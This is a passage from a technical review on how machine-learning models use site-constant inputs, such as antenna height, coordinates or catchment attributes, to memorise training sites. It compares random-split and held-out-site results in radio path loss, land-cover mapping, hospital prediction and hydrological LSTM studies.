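They also trained this six-input network 200 times to see how well its score at familiar sites predicted its score at new ones. The mean error was 5.91 dB on the validation rows, a random fifth of the British data, and 6.78 dB in Canada. The 20 networks with the lowest validation error had a slightly lower mean error in Canada, 6.69 dB. If the best validation scores had come from memorising cities, selecting those networks would more likely have made the Canadian results worse.

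None of these papers reports a comparison with a model that also uses transmitter height, and obstacle depth does not fully replace it. On a link with a clear view, the depth is zero whatever the height of the mast, so the inputs miss any remaining influence of height, such as its effect on the reflection from the ground. Such links are rare in the Ofcom data. In *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, Ethier trained a network to estimate its own margin of error. The margins were widest for links with a clear view, which Ethier attributes to the small number of them in training.

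### How studies that use height divide their data

Several other recent studies use the transmitter's height, but most split their data in ways that leave its role unclear. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 536,180 phone measurements from 23 base stations in six areas of an Indiana county for *Simulation-Driven Ensemble Machine Learning for Robust and Generalizable Path Loss Prediction*. One input is the base station's height above the surrounding terrain, which is constant for each station. They trained on half of an area's measurements and tested on the other half, and they don't describe separating the halves by base station. In the residential area, the RMSE was 7.3 dB.

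When Mohamed and colleagues instead trained on the urban area and tested on the residential one, the RMSE was 17.7 dB. Training on one of the two hilly areas gave 17.4 dB. Similar terrain helped, as a model trained on one hilly area had an RMSE of 8.4 dB on the other. The large rises occurred even though the team had already removed much of the site effect from the outcome. They had subtracted a reference level, measured in clear view of the same base station, from each signal strength, which cancels the station's transmitter power and antenna gain. Scores within an area are evidently a poor guide to performance in a new one. But buildings, terrain and base stations all change between areas, so the rise cannot be attributed to height.

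Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Model-Assisted Approach for Path Loss Prediction in Suburban Scenarios*, used data from Pingtan Island in China and gave their network the altitude of both antennas. They assigned whole driving routes to training, validation or testing, which is stricter than a random split because neighbouring points on a route stay in the same set. The RMSE was 4.04 dB. However, the transmitter was usually on a hilltop, and they do not state whether different routes shared a transmitter. If they did, the test measures how well the network predicts path loss on new roads around a transmitter it has already seen.

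The Tokyo study, *Effective outdoor pathloss prediction*, tests its network on transmitters held out of training. The network uses a map of building heights relative to the transmitter, so changing the antenna height shifts every value. The average RMSE over the four transmitters was 12.19 dB, compared with 13.46 to 14.65 dB for rival models. The study has no random-split score for the same area, so we can't measure how much holding out transmitters increases the error.

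Simulation can separate the effect of height from the effect of site because a simulated antenna can be placed at several heights in the same location, which a drive test with one mast per city cannot do. Tarhouni, Al-Zubi and Alouini (2025), in *Machine Learning-based Path Loss Prediction in Suburban Environment*, simulated three transmitter sites on a Saudi university campus at various heights. If every site has the same set of heights, a model cannot use height to identify a site, and differences within each site show the effect of height.

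*Channel Knowledge Maps for FR3 UAV Base Stations* offers similar variety, with drone-mounted transmitters at varying altitudes. It reports an RMSE of 1.93 dB over 14 unseen cities, from 1.61 dB in Halifax to 2.59 dB in Osaka. The task is much easier than predicting for a car in a street. The separate errors for clear and blocked links, 1.74 and 3.54 dB, imply that only about 7% of the test points were blocked, compared with 98.5% in the Ofcom data.

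### What a rise in error reveals about its cause

A rise in error at new sites shows that the model relied on something those sites do not share, but does not identify what. For Bonn, the formulas from the six-mast example give two possible explanations. If the forest gives a new gateway the site effect of the gateway nearest in height, which is the harmful kind of memorising, site effects with an SD of about 4.5 dB would produce roughly the observed rise. If it stores each gateway's effect but uses the average at a new gateway, which is harmless, site effects of about 6 dB would produce the same rise. Bitterling and colleagues do not estimate the size of the site effects, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

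Models without a site-constant input also do worse at new sites. The six-input British network's error was 0.9 dB higher in Canada than on its validation rows. For a three-input model, the typical error was 6.9 dB on validation rows and 7.4 dB in held-out cities. The error at the five easier Bonn gateways rose by about 0.8 dB, which is in the same range and gives no particular reason to suspect antenna height. The three difficult gateways do need a further explanation, but it could be as simple as which sites were in the training data. When Ethier and colleagues left Boston out of training, the error in Canada rose from 6.8 to 8.0 dB, even though the model had no height input.

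A good score at held-out sites doesn't prove that a model has learned the physics either. In *Reciprocity-Aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Map-Based Path Loss Prediction*, Dempsey, Ethier and Yanikomeroglu (2025) tested an image-based network that had an RMSE of 7.35 dB over the six held-out British cities. Path loss is normally the same in both directions, but when they swapped the transmitter and receiver in the test images and left the correct answers unchanged, the RMSE rose to 16.20 dB.

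In all six cities, the transmitter was usually the higher antenna and always on the same side of the image. The network relied on this arrangement, and testing on a held-out city could not reveal this because that city shared it. Adding 500 swapped examples per training city, 4% of the original number, reduced the error on swapped links to 7.76 dB.

Dempsey and colleagues could identify the cause because they changed one aspect of the input and kept the test cities the same. The equivalent experiment for antenna height would be to remove it or replace it with a meaningless number, retrain the model and test it on the same held-out sites.

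## Experiments that remove the suspect features

In a removal experiment, researchers train a model with and without a suspect feature, then score both versions on a random split and on held-out sites. If the feature improves the score on the random split but worsens it on held-out sites, as height did for the copying model in the six-mast example, it behaves as a site identifier. A feature that improves both scores carries some information that transfers to new sites.

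If removing height does not change the error at new sites, height may be harmless, or the benefit of modelling its real effect may roughly cancel the harm from memorising sites. If the error at the training sites does not change either, other columns may identify the sites just as well. An experimenter can check this by training a classifier to predict the site from the remaining inputs.

### Selecting features by their error at new locations

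Much of the evidence comes from environmental mapping, where a model learns from field measurements at a few locations to fill in a whole map. In *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018) predicted air temperature in Antarctica and soil water on an American farm. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation the predictions explain. R² was 0.90 for temperature and 0.92 for soil water on a random split, but 0.24 and 0.49 at held-out locations. Choosing the features that gave the lowest error at held-out locations raised these to 0.47 and 0.55, closing about a third of the gap in Antarctica and a seventh on the farm.

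Their method, forward feature selection, has four steps:

1. Divide the data into groups by location.
2. Train a model on every possible pair of features, score each pair by leaving out one group at a time, and keep the best pair.
3. Add each remaining feature to that pair in turn, and keep the one that lowers the held-out error most.
4. Repeat the third step until no feature lowers the error, then discard the rest.

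*Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications* (Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on a forest near Marburg in Germany. A random forest classified each square metre of an aerial image as one of ten types of land cover, such as beech, grassland, road or water. The training data were about 185,000 pixels from 364 hand-drawn polygons. The 16 features were the image's colours and quantities derived from them, elevation, slope, the direction the slope faces, latitude and longitude. An average polygon covers about 500 m², so coordinates and elevation are nearly constant within it.

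The researchers divided the area into 20 blocks and held out one at a time. The 16 features form 120 pairs, so the first round alone required training 2,400 forests, one for each pair and held-out block. They scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Features | Random split, kappa | Held-out blocks, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
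| Chosen by random-split score: latitude, longitude, elevation, slope direction | above 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chosen by held-out-block score: image features and slope | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Selection on the random split kept almost only location features, and the resulting forest was nearly perfect on familiar polygons but almost useless in new blocks. This is strong evidence that coordinates and elevation can act as identifiers. There is much weaker evidence that they did harm when the image features were also available. Dropping coordinates and elevation lowered the score by 0.12 on the random split and raised it by only 0.01 in new blocks. Meyer and colleagues chose the features on the same blocks that they used for the final score, and picking the best of more than a hundred combinations could produce a gain that small by chance.

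A second task gave a similar result. The forest predicted leaf area index, the area of leaves above each unit of ground, from 824 pixels in 11 clusters. Selecting features by held-out error again dropped coordinates and elevation, and kept only four satellite bands. The RMSE rose from 0.96 to 1.12 on the random split and fell from 1.25 to 1.20 at held-out clusters. Some of the remaining error came from extrapolation, because one cluster had higher values than all the others.

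The land-cover maps showed the harm more clearly than the scores did. With all 16 features, the model drew a straight boundary between beech and grassland that does not exist in the aerial image. It also put a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest ground and classified parts of some fields on the lowest ground as water. The model seems to have given new places the labels of training polygons at similar elevations. The straight lines disappeared when feature selection removed coordinates and elevation, although kappa hardly changed.

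Selecting features by importance score did not help. Recursive feature elimination, a common method, starts with every feature and repeatedly drops the least important. It removed none of the 16 land-cover features, because longitude, latitude and elevation ranked highest. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for forward selection, notes that the usual version of recursive elimination ranks features by randomly resampling rows, regardless of where the rows come from.

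Forward selection would take little computation on the Bonn radio data described in the previous section. With 11 inputs and eight gateways, the first round would require training 440 forests. However, the choice of features would depend heavily on the three difficult gateways.

### Comparing whole sources of data

Two studies from 2026 made similar comparisons between entire sets of inputs. In *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, Kang (2026) used images from Korean farms to ask whether a near-infrared camera helps farm machinery recognise drivable ground. The dataset's own split keeps each drive entirely in training or entirely in validation, but separate drives pass through the same plots.

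Kang found that near-infrared was far better than colour at finding the edge of a paddy field with the dataset's own split, but worse with the sites held apart. The measure was intersection over union, the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area that either covers. Holding the sites apart lowered near-infrared's score from 0.339 to 0.015 and raised colour's from 0.009 to 0.059.

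Those figures come from different test images, so Kang also compared models on the same 322 images from one site. A near-infrared model trained on other images from the site scored 0.172, while one trained without any images from the site scored 0.016. Training on images from the site raised the score per image by an average of 0.067 for near-infrared and lowered it by 0.008 for colour. Near-infrared's lead therefore came from recognising the site, though the 322 images come from only four drives.

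Kang's results also show that holding out a single site can mislead. On tilled paddy, combining the two cameras did better than colour alone by 0.032 at one held-out site and by 0.010 at another, but worse by 0.075 at the third. Testing only at the first site might have led someone to buy the second camera. A removal experiment should therefore hold out each site in turn and base its conclusion on how many sites show the same effect.

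*Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) compared two sets of inputs to wildfire models. One was 22 physical variables, such as rainfall, temperature and distance to a road. The other was 64 numbers that a Google model computes for each place from satellite and other data. The paper trained models in the Australian state of Victoria and tested them on two nearby regions with similar climates. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). With the physical variables, AUROC fell by about 25% on average in the new regions. With the 64 numbers, it rose by about 4% in one region and fell by about 2% in the other.

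Elevation cannot explain the larger fall, because the researchers had already dropped it for overlapping with other variables. They replaced every input at once, so the comparison can't show which inputs caused the fall.

### Leached metals at four coal-ash sites

In *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard*, Karim, Nojabaei and Foroutan (2026) tried to map groundwater contamination around four power stations in Virginia. At each monitoring well, they divided the concentration of each metal by a reference limit and added up the ratios. They interpolated these totals between wells, then labelled the lowest quarter of each site "lower hazard" and the rest "higher hazard". A random forest predicted each pixel's label from 65 features describing vegetation, soil, climate, water, terrain and land cover.

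For the tests within a site, they trained on some blocks of land and tested on others, with a 160 m gap between them. This is stricter than a random split of pixels, but the model has still trained on data from the same site. The forest's accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.92. When it trained on three sites and predicted the fourth, accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.75. Labelling every pixel "higher hazard" would have scored between 0.74 and 0.76, and the forest gave nearly every pixel that label. At the Glen Lyn power station, it correctly labelled 5 of the 13,031 lower-hazard pixels. Its best result was at Possum Point, where it correctly labelled 332 of 12,299.

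Karim and colleagues partly blame the coarse soil and climate data, which have a resolution of 250 m for soil texture, 1 km for land-surface temperature and about 12 km for humidity. These inputs change smoothly across a site, as the interpolated hazard does, so the forest can use them much like map coordinates. Their levels and ranges also differ between sites, so what the forest learns at three sites may not apply at the fourth.

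The researchers had tried to prevent this by standardising each feature within each site (subtracting the site's mean and dividing by its standard deviation), but the failure persisted. After the subtraction, a site-constant feature is zero at every site and can't identify any of them. The sites also had almost no differences in average outcome to memorise, because about a quarter of the pixels at each one were "lower hazard" by definition. Stored site averages therefore cannot be the main cause. More plausibly, the forest learned each site's layout, such as warmer ground coinciding with higher hazard, which differed at the next site.

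The study also includes a removal experiment, with these kappa scores on test blocks within each site:

| Features | Glen Lyn | Bremo | Chesterfield | Possum Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 0.787 | 0.167 | 0.423 | 0.671 |
| Vegetation and satellite bands only (39) | 0.698 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| Soil, climate, water, terrain and land cover only (26) | 0.778 | 0.329 | 0.535 | 0.670 |
| Distance to the coal ash only | 0.082 | 0.456 | 0.163 | 0.262 |

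Removing the vegetation features barely worsened the score at two sites and improved it at the other two, while removing the environmental features worsened it at all four. At Bremo, distance to the ash alone gave a better score than any other feature set, so even a fairly good score there can come from little more than position.

Karim and colleagues did not score the reduced models at held-out sites, so the experiment cannot show whether soil and climate made predictions there worse. The vegetation-only model would have been the most informative one to test. Near the wells at three of the four sites, two satellite measures of chlorophyll fell as contamination rose, although the trend was statistically clear only at Bremo. That relationship is more likely to hold at a new site than one based on a site's position on a coarse soil map.

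### A hospital indicator and GroupDRO

An explicit site code is the easiest identifier to remove. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) removed one in *ARMD-Predict*, a study of 7.5 million laboratory results from four American academic medical centres. Their models predict from a patient's records whether an antibiotic will work against the bacteria in a urine, blood or respiratory sample. They trained the models on data from all four centres together, with and without a hospital indicator. For inpatient urine samples, the median AUROC over 28 combinations of antibiotic and hospital was 0.765 with the indicator, and removing it changed the median by less than 0.001. The researchers left the indicator out of the models they released.

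The test patients were new, but they came from hospitals in the training data, so this result covers only familiar sites. Even there, AUROC is poor at detecting a stored site effect, because each of the 28 figures measures how well the model ranks patients within one hospital. If a model raises every patient's estimate at a hospital by the same amount on the log-odds scale, neither the ranking nor the AUROC changes.

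The models may also have been able to identify the hospital without the indicator. One input, a national index of neighbourhood deprivation from 1 to 100, has a median of 3 among Stanford's patients and 80 among East Carolina University Health's. The models also use 506 columns describing other illnesses. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of feature importance does not rule out inputs acting as proxies for the site.

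They also tried group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error over all rows, so large or easy groups can dominate. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group, here a hospital, currently has the highest error. At Mass General Brigham, its median AUROC over 24 combinations was 0.711, compared with 0.720 for ordinary pooled training. This test, too, was at a hospital that had supplied training data.

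GroupDRO aims to reduce error for the known group with the highest error, rather than to predict well for an unknown group, so nothing in it discourages memorising sites. In the six-mast example, a model that memorises the sites has only row noise left as error at every training site, whereas a model that ignores height does worst at the site whose effect is furthest from the average. GroupDRO concentrates on that site, so it would favour memorising even more strongly than ordinary training does.

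The researchers held out each hospital in turn to test a correction for local resistance rates. The correction divides a patient's predicted odds of resistance by the average odds in the training data, then multiplies by the average odds at the new hospital. For example, if the average resistance rate is 20% in the training data and 40% at the new hospital, a predicted 30% chance of resistance becomes 53%. The correction reduced calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in 15 of 20 combinations of model and hospital. The mean error fell from 0.044 to 0.033.

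This approach gives the model a local measurement of part of the site effect, so the model does not have to infer that part from an identifier. The test was somewhat easier than real use because it used the held-out hospital's actual resistance rate, which a real hospital would have to estimate from past records. A network operator could do something similar by measuring a few links around a new mast and shifting all the predictions there by the average error.

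### When held-out tests are too pessimistic

Holding out whole areas can also understate a map's accuracy. Kang reports that Wadoux and colleagues (2021) found such tests "grossly pessimistic" about accuracy within a sampled region, because they score the model only where there are no training data. If measurements cover a region evenly, most of the map lies close to one of them, so removing a large block makes the model predict farther from its training data than it will in use.

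Kang replies that the farm study measures transfer to an unseen site, which is what a machine needs on a new field. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) likewise bases the choice of data split on intended use. A random split may be enough if the predictions stay within the sampled area and the training data cover it uniformly. But Meyer and Ludwig (2026), in *Introduction to CAST*, point out that field data are often extremely clustered, and so don't cover the area uniformly.

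The Marburg map falls between the two cases. Its polygons cover about 2.5% of the image, so a random split, which puts pixels from the same polygon in training and test data, is far too easy. Holding out blocks is probably too hard, because each of the 20 blocks is about 600 m across and many parts of the map are closer to a polygon than the middle of a held-out block is to the nearest training polygon. The kappa of the all-feature map is therefore probably between 0.55 and 0.99, but neither test shows where in that range.

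The dispute also affects which features to remove. In the six-mast example, suppose that a share p of future predictions concerns the six familiar masts and the rest concern new ones. The expected squared errors are then

copying by height: 36p + 108(1 − p)

ignoring height: 66p + 78(1 − p)

The models with and without height perform equally well at p = 0.5. Including height helps someone who mostly fills gaps around existing masts, even though it would fail a held-out-site test, but hurts someone who mostly plans new masts. For any p, a site code that falls back on the average for unknown masts does at least as well as either model, because it matches the better one at both existing and new masts.

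## Experiments that replace real attributes with random numbers

Removing a feature from a model takes away both a measurement and a way to tell the sites apart. Replacing the feature with a random number takes away only the measurement, provided that the experimenter draws one number for each site and repeats it in all of that site's rows. If the score at familiar sites stays the same, the model needed the real feature there only to identify each site. The height in the six-mast example was already equivalent to a random number because it had no effect on path loss.

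At new sites the experimenter draws fresh random numbers, which carry no information about those sites. A model that has learned to copy from old sites with similar numbers will do worse there than a model with no site-constant inputs, and the difference measures the harm from copying. Real attributes bring the same risk but may also carry useful information. How much better a model does at new sites with real attributes than with random numbers shows how much of that information transfers. The attributes are worth including if the model also does better than one with no site-constant inputs.

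One could run such an experiment on the Bonn radio data by shuffling the eight antenna heights among the gateways, retraining the random forest and running both tests again, then repeating this a few dozen times. The most direct evidence so far comes from hydrology, where researchers have tried random numbers in models that predict river flow and groundwater levels from the weather.

### River models and "entity awareness"

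A catchment, or basin, is the land that drains to one point on a river, where a gauge measures the flow. Catchments respond differently to the same storm. Steep rock with thin soil can produce a flood within hours, while deep sand may release the water over months. Site effects in hydrology are therefore mostly differences in how catchments respond to weather, rather than constant offsets, and a model that can identify a catchment can memorise its response.

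Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained a single neural network on 531 American catchments. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the weather one day at a time and keeps a running memory. Each day it updates every memory cell by the rule

c[t] = f[t] × c[t−1] + i[t] × g[t]

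Here c[t] is the content of the cell on day t, and g[t] is new information computed from that day's weather and the network's previous state. The forget gate f[t] and the input gate i[t], both between 0 and 1, set how much old content the cell keeps and how much new information it adds. A third gate sets how much of the memory reaches the output. A cell can thus behave like a snowpack, filling in winter and emptying in spring. Their network had 256 cells and read 270 days of weather to predict the flow on the last day.

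The researchers also supplied 27 attributes of each catchment, such as its elevation, aridity, forest cover and soil. In one version they appended the attributes to every day's weather. In another, which they named the Entity-Aware LSTM, the attributes alone determined the input gate:

i = sigmoid(W·a + v)

where a is the list of attributes, W and v are weights that the network learns, and the sigmoid function squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The gate is then fixed for each catchment and controls which memory cells its weather can fill. The idea was that similar catchments would share cells, so that training on one would improve predictions for others like it.

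Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

An NSE of 1 means a perfect prediction, and always predicting the catchment's own average scores 0. The median NSE over the catchments was 0.59 without attributes, 0.73 with the attributes appended to the weather, and 0.71 with the Entity-Aware LSTM. The number of catchments where the network did no better than the average fell from 28 without attributes to 2 with them appended and 3 with the Entity-Aware LSTM.

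Kratzert and colleagues concluded that the attributes contain information that distinguishes the behaviour of different catchments. But a serial number would also distinguish them, and the test could not show whether the attributes did more than that. They trained on the years 1999 to 2008 and tested on 1989 to 1999 at the same 531 catchments, so every site was in both sets, as in a random split. They also found that the trained input gates grouped the catchments much as a hydrologist would expect. This is fairly weak evidence of transfer, since the gate is a smooth function of the attributes and tends to give similar values to catchments with similar attributes anyway.

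### Learned codes and random vectors

Later in 2019, some of the same researchers replaced the 27 real attributes with 20 numbers for each of 528 catchments (Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues, *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information*). The numbers had no initial meaning, and training adjusted them along with the network's other weights. The median NSE was 0.73 and the mean 0.69, the same as with the real attributes. Supplying both the numbers and the attributes left the median at 0.73 and raised the mean only to 0.70.

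Training could move the learned codes of similar catchments closer together, so that the network rediscovers something like the real attributes. Fixed random numbers prevent this. Li, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *Regionalization in a global hydrologic deep learning model*, assigned each catchment a list of random values and obtained accuracy comparable to that with real descriptors, again at catchments with flow records in the training data. They also report that longer lists helped when the real descriptors were uncertain or insufficient. A likely reason is that longer lists make sites easier to separate. A weighted sum of k random numbers plus a constant can match any values at up to k + 1 sites, so with longer lists the network can use a simpler function to store what is peculiar to each site.

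The real attributes may still be informative despite these results. Nine years of daily flow give the network about 3,300 observations of how each catchment responds to weather. The network can learn the response from these, so even a perfect description of the soil might add nothing. Shalev and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and point out that their code cannot be used at a catchment without flow records, where they expect real attributes to remain useful. Testing that expectation requires holding out whole catchments from training.

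### Real and random attributes at 108 German wells

Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, ran such a test on groundwater. By then, hydrologists applied the term "entity-aware" to networks in general that receive site attributes along with the weather. The data were weekly water levels from 108 wells across Germany, chosen partly because the weather dominates their rise and fall. The researchers trained one network on all the wells with each of these sets of site-constant inputs:

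- 18 environmental attributes from maps and weather records, including groundwater recharge, soil type, land cover, distance to the nearest stream and average rainfall.
- 9 time-series features calculated from the well's own past levels, such as the strength of the annual cycle and the length of the longest decline.
- 9 or 18 random integers from 0 to 9, to match the sizes of the real sets.
- No site-constant inputs.

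Nine random digits have a billion possible combinations, so the chance that any two of the 108 wells share all nine is about six in a million. The network processed 52 weeks of weather with an LSTM and the site-constant inputs in a separate branch, then joined the two branches near the output. The test period was 2012 to 2015, after the training period. For the test on held-out wells, the researchers divided the wells into ten groups and left out each in turn. They trained every version ten times from different random starting weights.

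The held-out results contained an error, which the team corrected in April 2025. The table gives both the original and corrected average NSE.

| Site-constant inputs | Known wells | New wells, as first published | New wells, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental attributes | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.711 |
| 18 random integers | 0.822 | 0.677 | 0.687 |
| 9 time-series features | 0.823 | 0.691 | 0.800 |
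| 9 random integers | 0.814 | 0.682 | 0.662 |
| None | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.732 |

At known wells, the 18 random integers did as well as the 18 environmental attributes, and both did much better than using no site-constant inputs. The random integers were enough for one network to match the 108 separate models of an earlier study, which trained one model per well with slightly different weather inputs and averaged 0.813.

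The networks stored how each well responds to the weather. They could not have relied on differences in average level between wells, because the researchers had rescaled each well's record to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training. Site-constant inputs helped most at wells with unusual responses. At one of them, the NSE was 0.17 without these inputs and above 0.8 with any of the sets, real or random. At more typical wells, the network could score above 0.8 without them.

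Heudorfer and colleagues also measured permutation importance by shuffling one input at a time. The environmental attributes scored about as low as the random integers, and all scored far below the weather inputs. These low scores understate how much the network relied on the well's identity, because shuffling one of 18 attributes leaves 17 that may still identify the well. Leaving out all 18 lowered the NSE by nearly 0.09.

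### What the correction changed

The first version of the study reported nearly equal scores for real and random inputs at new wells as well. It concluded that the network used all of them only as unique identifiers and could not learn from similarities between wells. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2025), in *Corrigendum to "On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models"*, then disclosed that a line of code for the held-out runs had paired wells with the wrong site-constant features. A well in sand might have received the attributes of a well in fractured rock. The "real" attributes were in effect shuffled, so they could not be expected to do better than random numbers. The results for known wells came from other code and did not change.

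With the pairing corrected, the time-series features raised the NSE at new wells to 0.80, nearly as high as at known wells. The network can therefore transfer what it learns from one well to another when wells with similar feature values behave similarly. This contradicts part of the original conclusion, but Heudorfer and colleagues maintain that their overall conclusions stand because the time-series features were not their main concern.

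These features are calculated from a well's own past levels, so they aren't available for a place without a well, which seriously limits their practical use. The held-out wells were new to the network but had years of records. The local resistance rates in the hospital study also worked by measuring part of the site effect at the site.

The original conclusion mostly holds for the environmental attributes, which are available everywhere. The network using them scored 0.711 at new wells, below the 0.732 it scored without site-constant inputs. This was only 0.024 higher than with 18 random integers, and the scores of the ten runs overlapped widely, with 10th to 90th percentile ranges of 0.64 to 0.76 for the attributes and 0.61 to 0.74 for the integers. The attributes probably carried a little information that transfers to new wells, but not enough to make up for the harm from copying.

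The random integers measure that harm most cleanly because they cannot have any real effect. Adding nine of them raised the NSE by 0.079 at known wells and lowered it by 0.070 at new ones. In the six-mast example, the copying model gained exactly as much at known sites as it lost at new ones, while a site code that fell back on the average for unknown sites lost nothing. By this rough comparison, the network with nine integers was close to full copying. With 18 integers, the gain was 0.087 and the loss 0.045, about half-way between copying and falling back on the average. This may be because a new well's 18 integers are not especially close to those of any one known well, so the network blends the responses of several.

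### Physical attributes at 531 American catchments

Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz repeated part of the experiment on the American river data in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (2025). They criticised the groundwater study, whose lead author was also Heudorfer, for processing the weather and the site-constant inputs in separate branches of the network. They considered this design out of date and blamed it for an "implausible loss" at new wells. They also noted that the dataset was small and biased towards wells that are easy to predict from the weather, and that attributes of underground rock are less certain than those of the land surface. The journal accepted their paper in February 2025, two months before the correction appeared, and part of the loss they blamed on the design came from the coding error. The time-series result also shows that the two-branch design does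 not prevent transfer.

For the river study, they appended the site-constant inputs to each day's weather, as Kratzert and colleagues had done. They compared networks given the same 27 physical attributes, 30 weather summaries (the means and standard deviations of the 15 weather series that the network already received), or no site-constant inputs. They ran the held-out test five times, each time training on 80% of the catchments and testing on the other 20%.

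At known catchments, the network with physical attributes matched an established benchmark whose median NSE was about 0.80. At new catchments, the three versions scored between 0.639 and 0.690. The network with physical attributes scored highest in both tests, the one with weather summaries was close behind, and the one without site-constant inputs scored lowest. Real attributes therefore helped slightly at new sites, unlike the environmental attributes of the German wells. Heudorfer and colleagues recommend on this basis that practitioners keep using the full set for now.

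They nevertheless conclude that the attributes probably serve mainly as identifiers at known catchments, because most of the attributes' advantage disappeared at new ones. The study didn't test random numbers, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the groundwater result. The weather summaries can't substitute for random numbers, because the network receives one year of weather at a time and a long-term average adds information about the local climate. Climate affects how a river responds, so that information could legitimately help at a new site.

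The physical attributes' advantage over the weather summaries may be less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers compared the distributions of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In one comparison of these two versions, a gap of 0.048 gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³. A gap of 0.047 between their network and the benchmark gave a p-value of 0.6, which they treated as no difference. Judging by the p-values, the first test appears to have counted 100 resampled scores from each catchment as separate observations, 53,100 in all, while the second counted one score per catchment. With one score per catchment, the gap of 0.048 would also have a p-value of about 0.6, and a larger gap of 0.104, reported for another comparison of the same two versions, would have one of about 0.006. Ordinary standard errors for antenna height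 are too small for the same reason, because they treat rows from one site as independent. A paired test, which compares the versions at each catchment, would be more sensitive and suit the data better.

The researchers also tested whether the network had learned the effect of an attribute or only its association with particular places. They chose 63 catchments where clearing forest would very likely increase the flow, since trees return much of the rain to the air. Without retraining the network, they halved the forest cover in its inputs and reduced two measures of leaf and vegetation density by 18%. The predicted flow rose by 6.9% on average, but the rise was statistically significant in only two of the five training runs. The predicted flow fell in 43% of the catchments, although no fall after forest loss has been observed in the field experiments that the researchers rely on.

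Tossing a coin for each catchment would produce that few falls, or fewer, about one time in six, so the direction of the predictions at individual catchments is weak evidence that the network had learned the effect of forests. Memorisation is not the only possible cause, though. Forest cover varies with rainfall, slope and soil, and the training data include no catchment both before and after its forest was cleared. Even a network that had learned a general pattern across catchments could therefore have attributed part of the effect of climate to trees.

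Entity-aware models can perform well at new sites. Kratzert and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which an LSTM with attributes, tested at catchments outside its training data, outperformed on average a conventional model tuned to each of those catchments. This is good evidence that LSTMs transfer to new rivers, but it doesn't show how much the attributes contribute, because an LSTM without attributes also transfers well. Heudorfer and colleagues agree that performance at new catchments is remarkably high and attribute most of it to the weather inputs.

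### Changing how the attributes enter the network

Liesch and Ohmer (2026), in *Strategies for incorporating static features into global deep learning models*, tested directly whether the network's design was to blame. They used 667 German wells with weekly records from 1991 to 2022 and compared four designs:

- Repetition appends the attributes to the weather at every time step, as in the American river studies.
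- Concatenation processes them in a separate branch, as in the 2024 groundwater study.
- Attention uses them to decide how much weight each past week receives.
- Initialisation uses them to set the contents of the LSTM's memory before it reads any weather.

The table gives the median NSE for the years 2013 to 2022. New wells are those left out of training in a ten-fold test.

| Design | Environmental, known wells | Environmental, new wells | Time-series, known wells | Time-series, new wells |
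|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Concatenation | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Initialisation | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| No site-constant inputs | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In every design, environmental attributes raised the score by 0.04 to 0.08 at known wells but by no more than 0.01 at new ones, where time-series features raised it by 0.05 to 0.09. Repetition and concatenation had the same median at new wells, so the separate branch does not explain why the attributes failed to transfer in the 2024 study.

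Liesch and Ohmer mainly blame the quality of the environmental data. Nobody measures properties such as hydraulic conductivity (how easily water flows through the ground) at every well, so the values come from interpolation between sparse measurements or from regional maps. An inaccurate value can still identify a well perfectly, but it is much less useful for finding other wells that behave the same way.

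### Whether more sites cure the problem

The 2024 study suggested that 108 wells might be too few and proposed a larger test. In the larger study, with 667 wells, environmental attributes were roughly neutral at new sites instead of slightly harmful. The extra wells may have contributed to this, but the larger study also used many more weather inputs, including soil moisture and snowmelt, and excluded wells that a separate model could not predict with an NSE above 0.7. To isolate the effect of the number of wells, a test would need to train the same network on random subsets of different sizes and score each trained version at the same held-out sites.

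Geometry may explain why a sixfold increase in the number of sites achieves so little. If J sites are spread evenly over k independent attributes, the distance from a new site to its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to J^(−1/k). Going from 108 to 667 sites reduces that distance to about a sixth of its original value with one attribute, but only to about 90% with 18. Real attributes are correlated, so the benefit would be larger, but far more sites are still needed with many attributes than with one before new sites have close matches.

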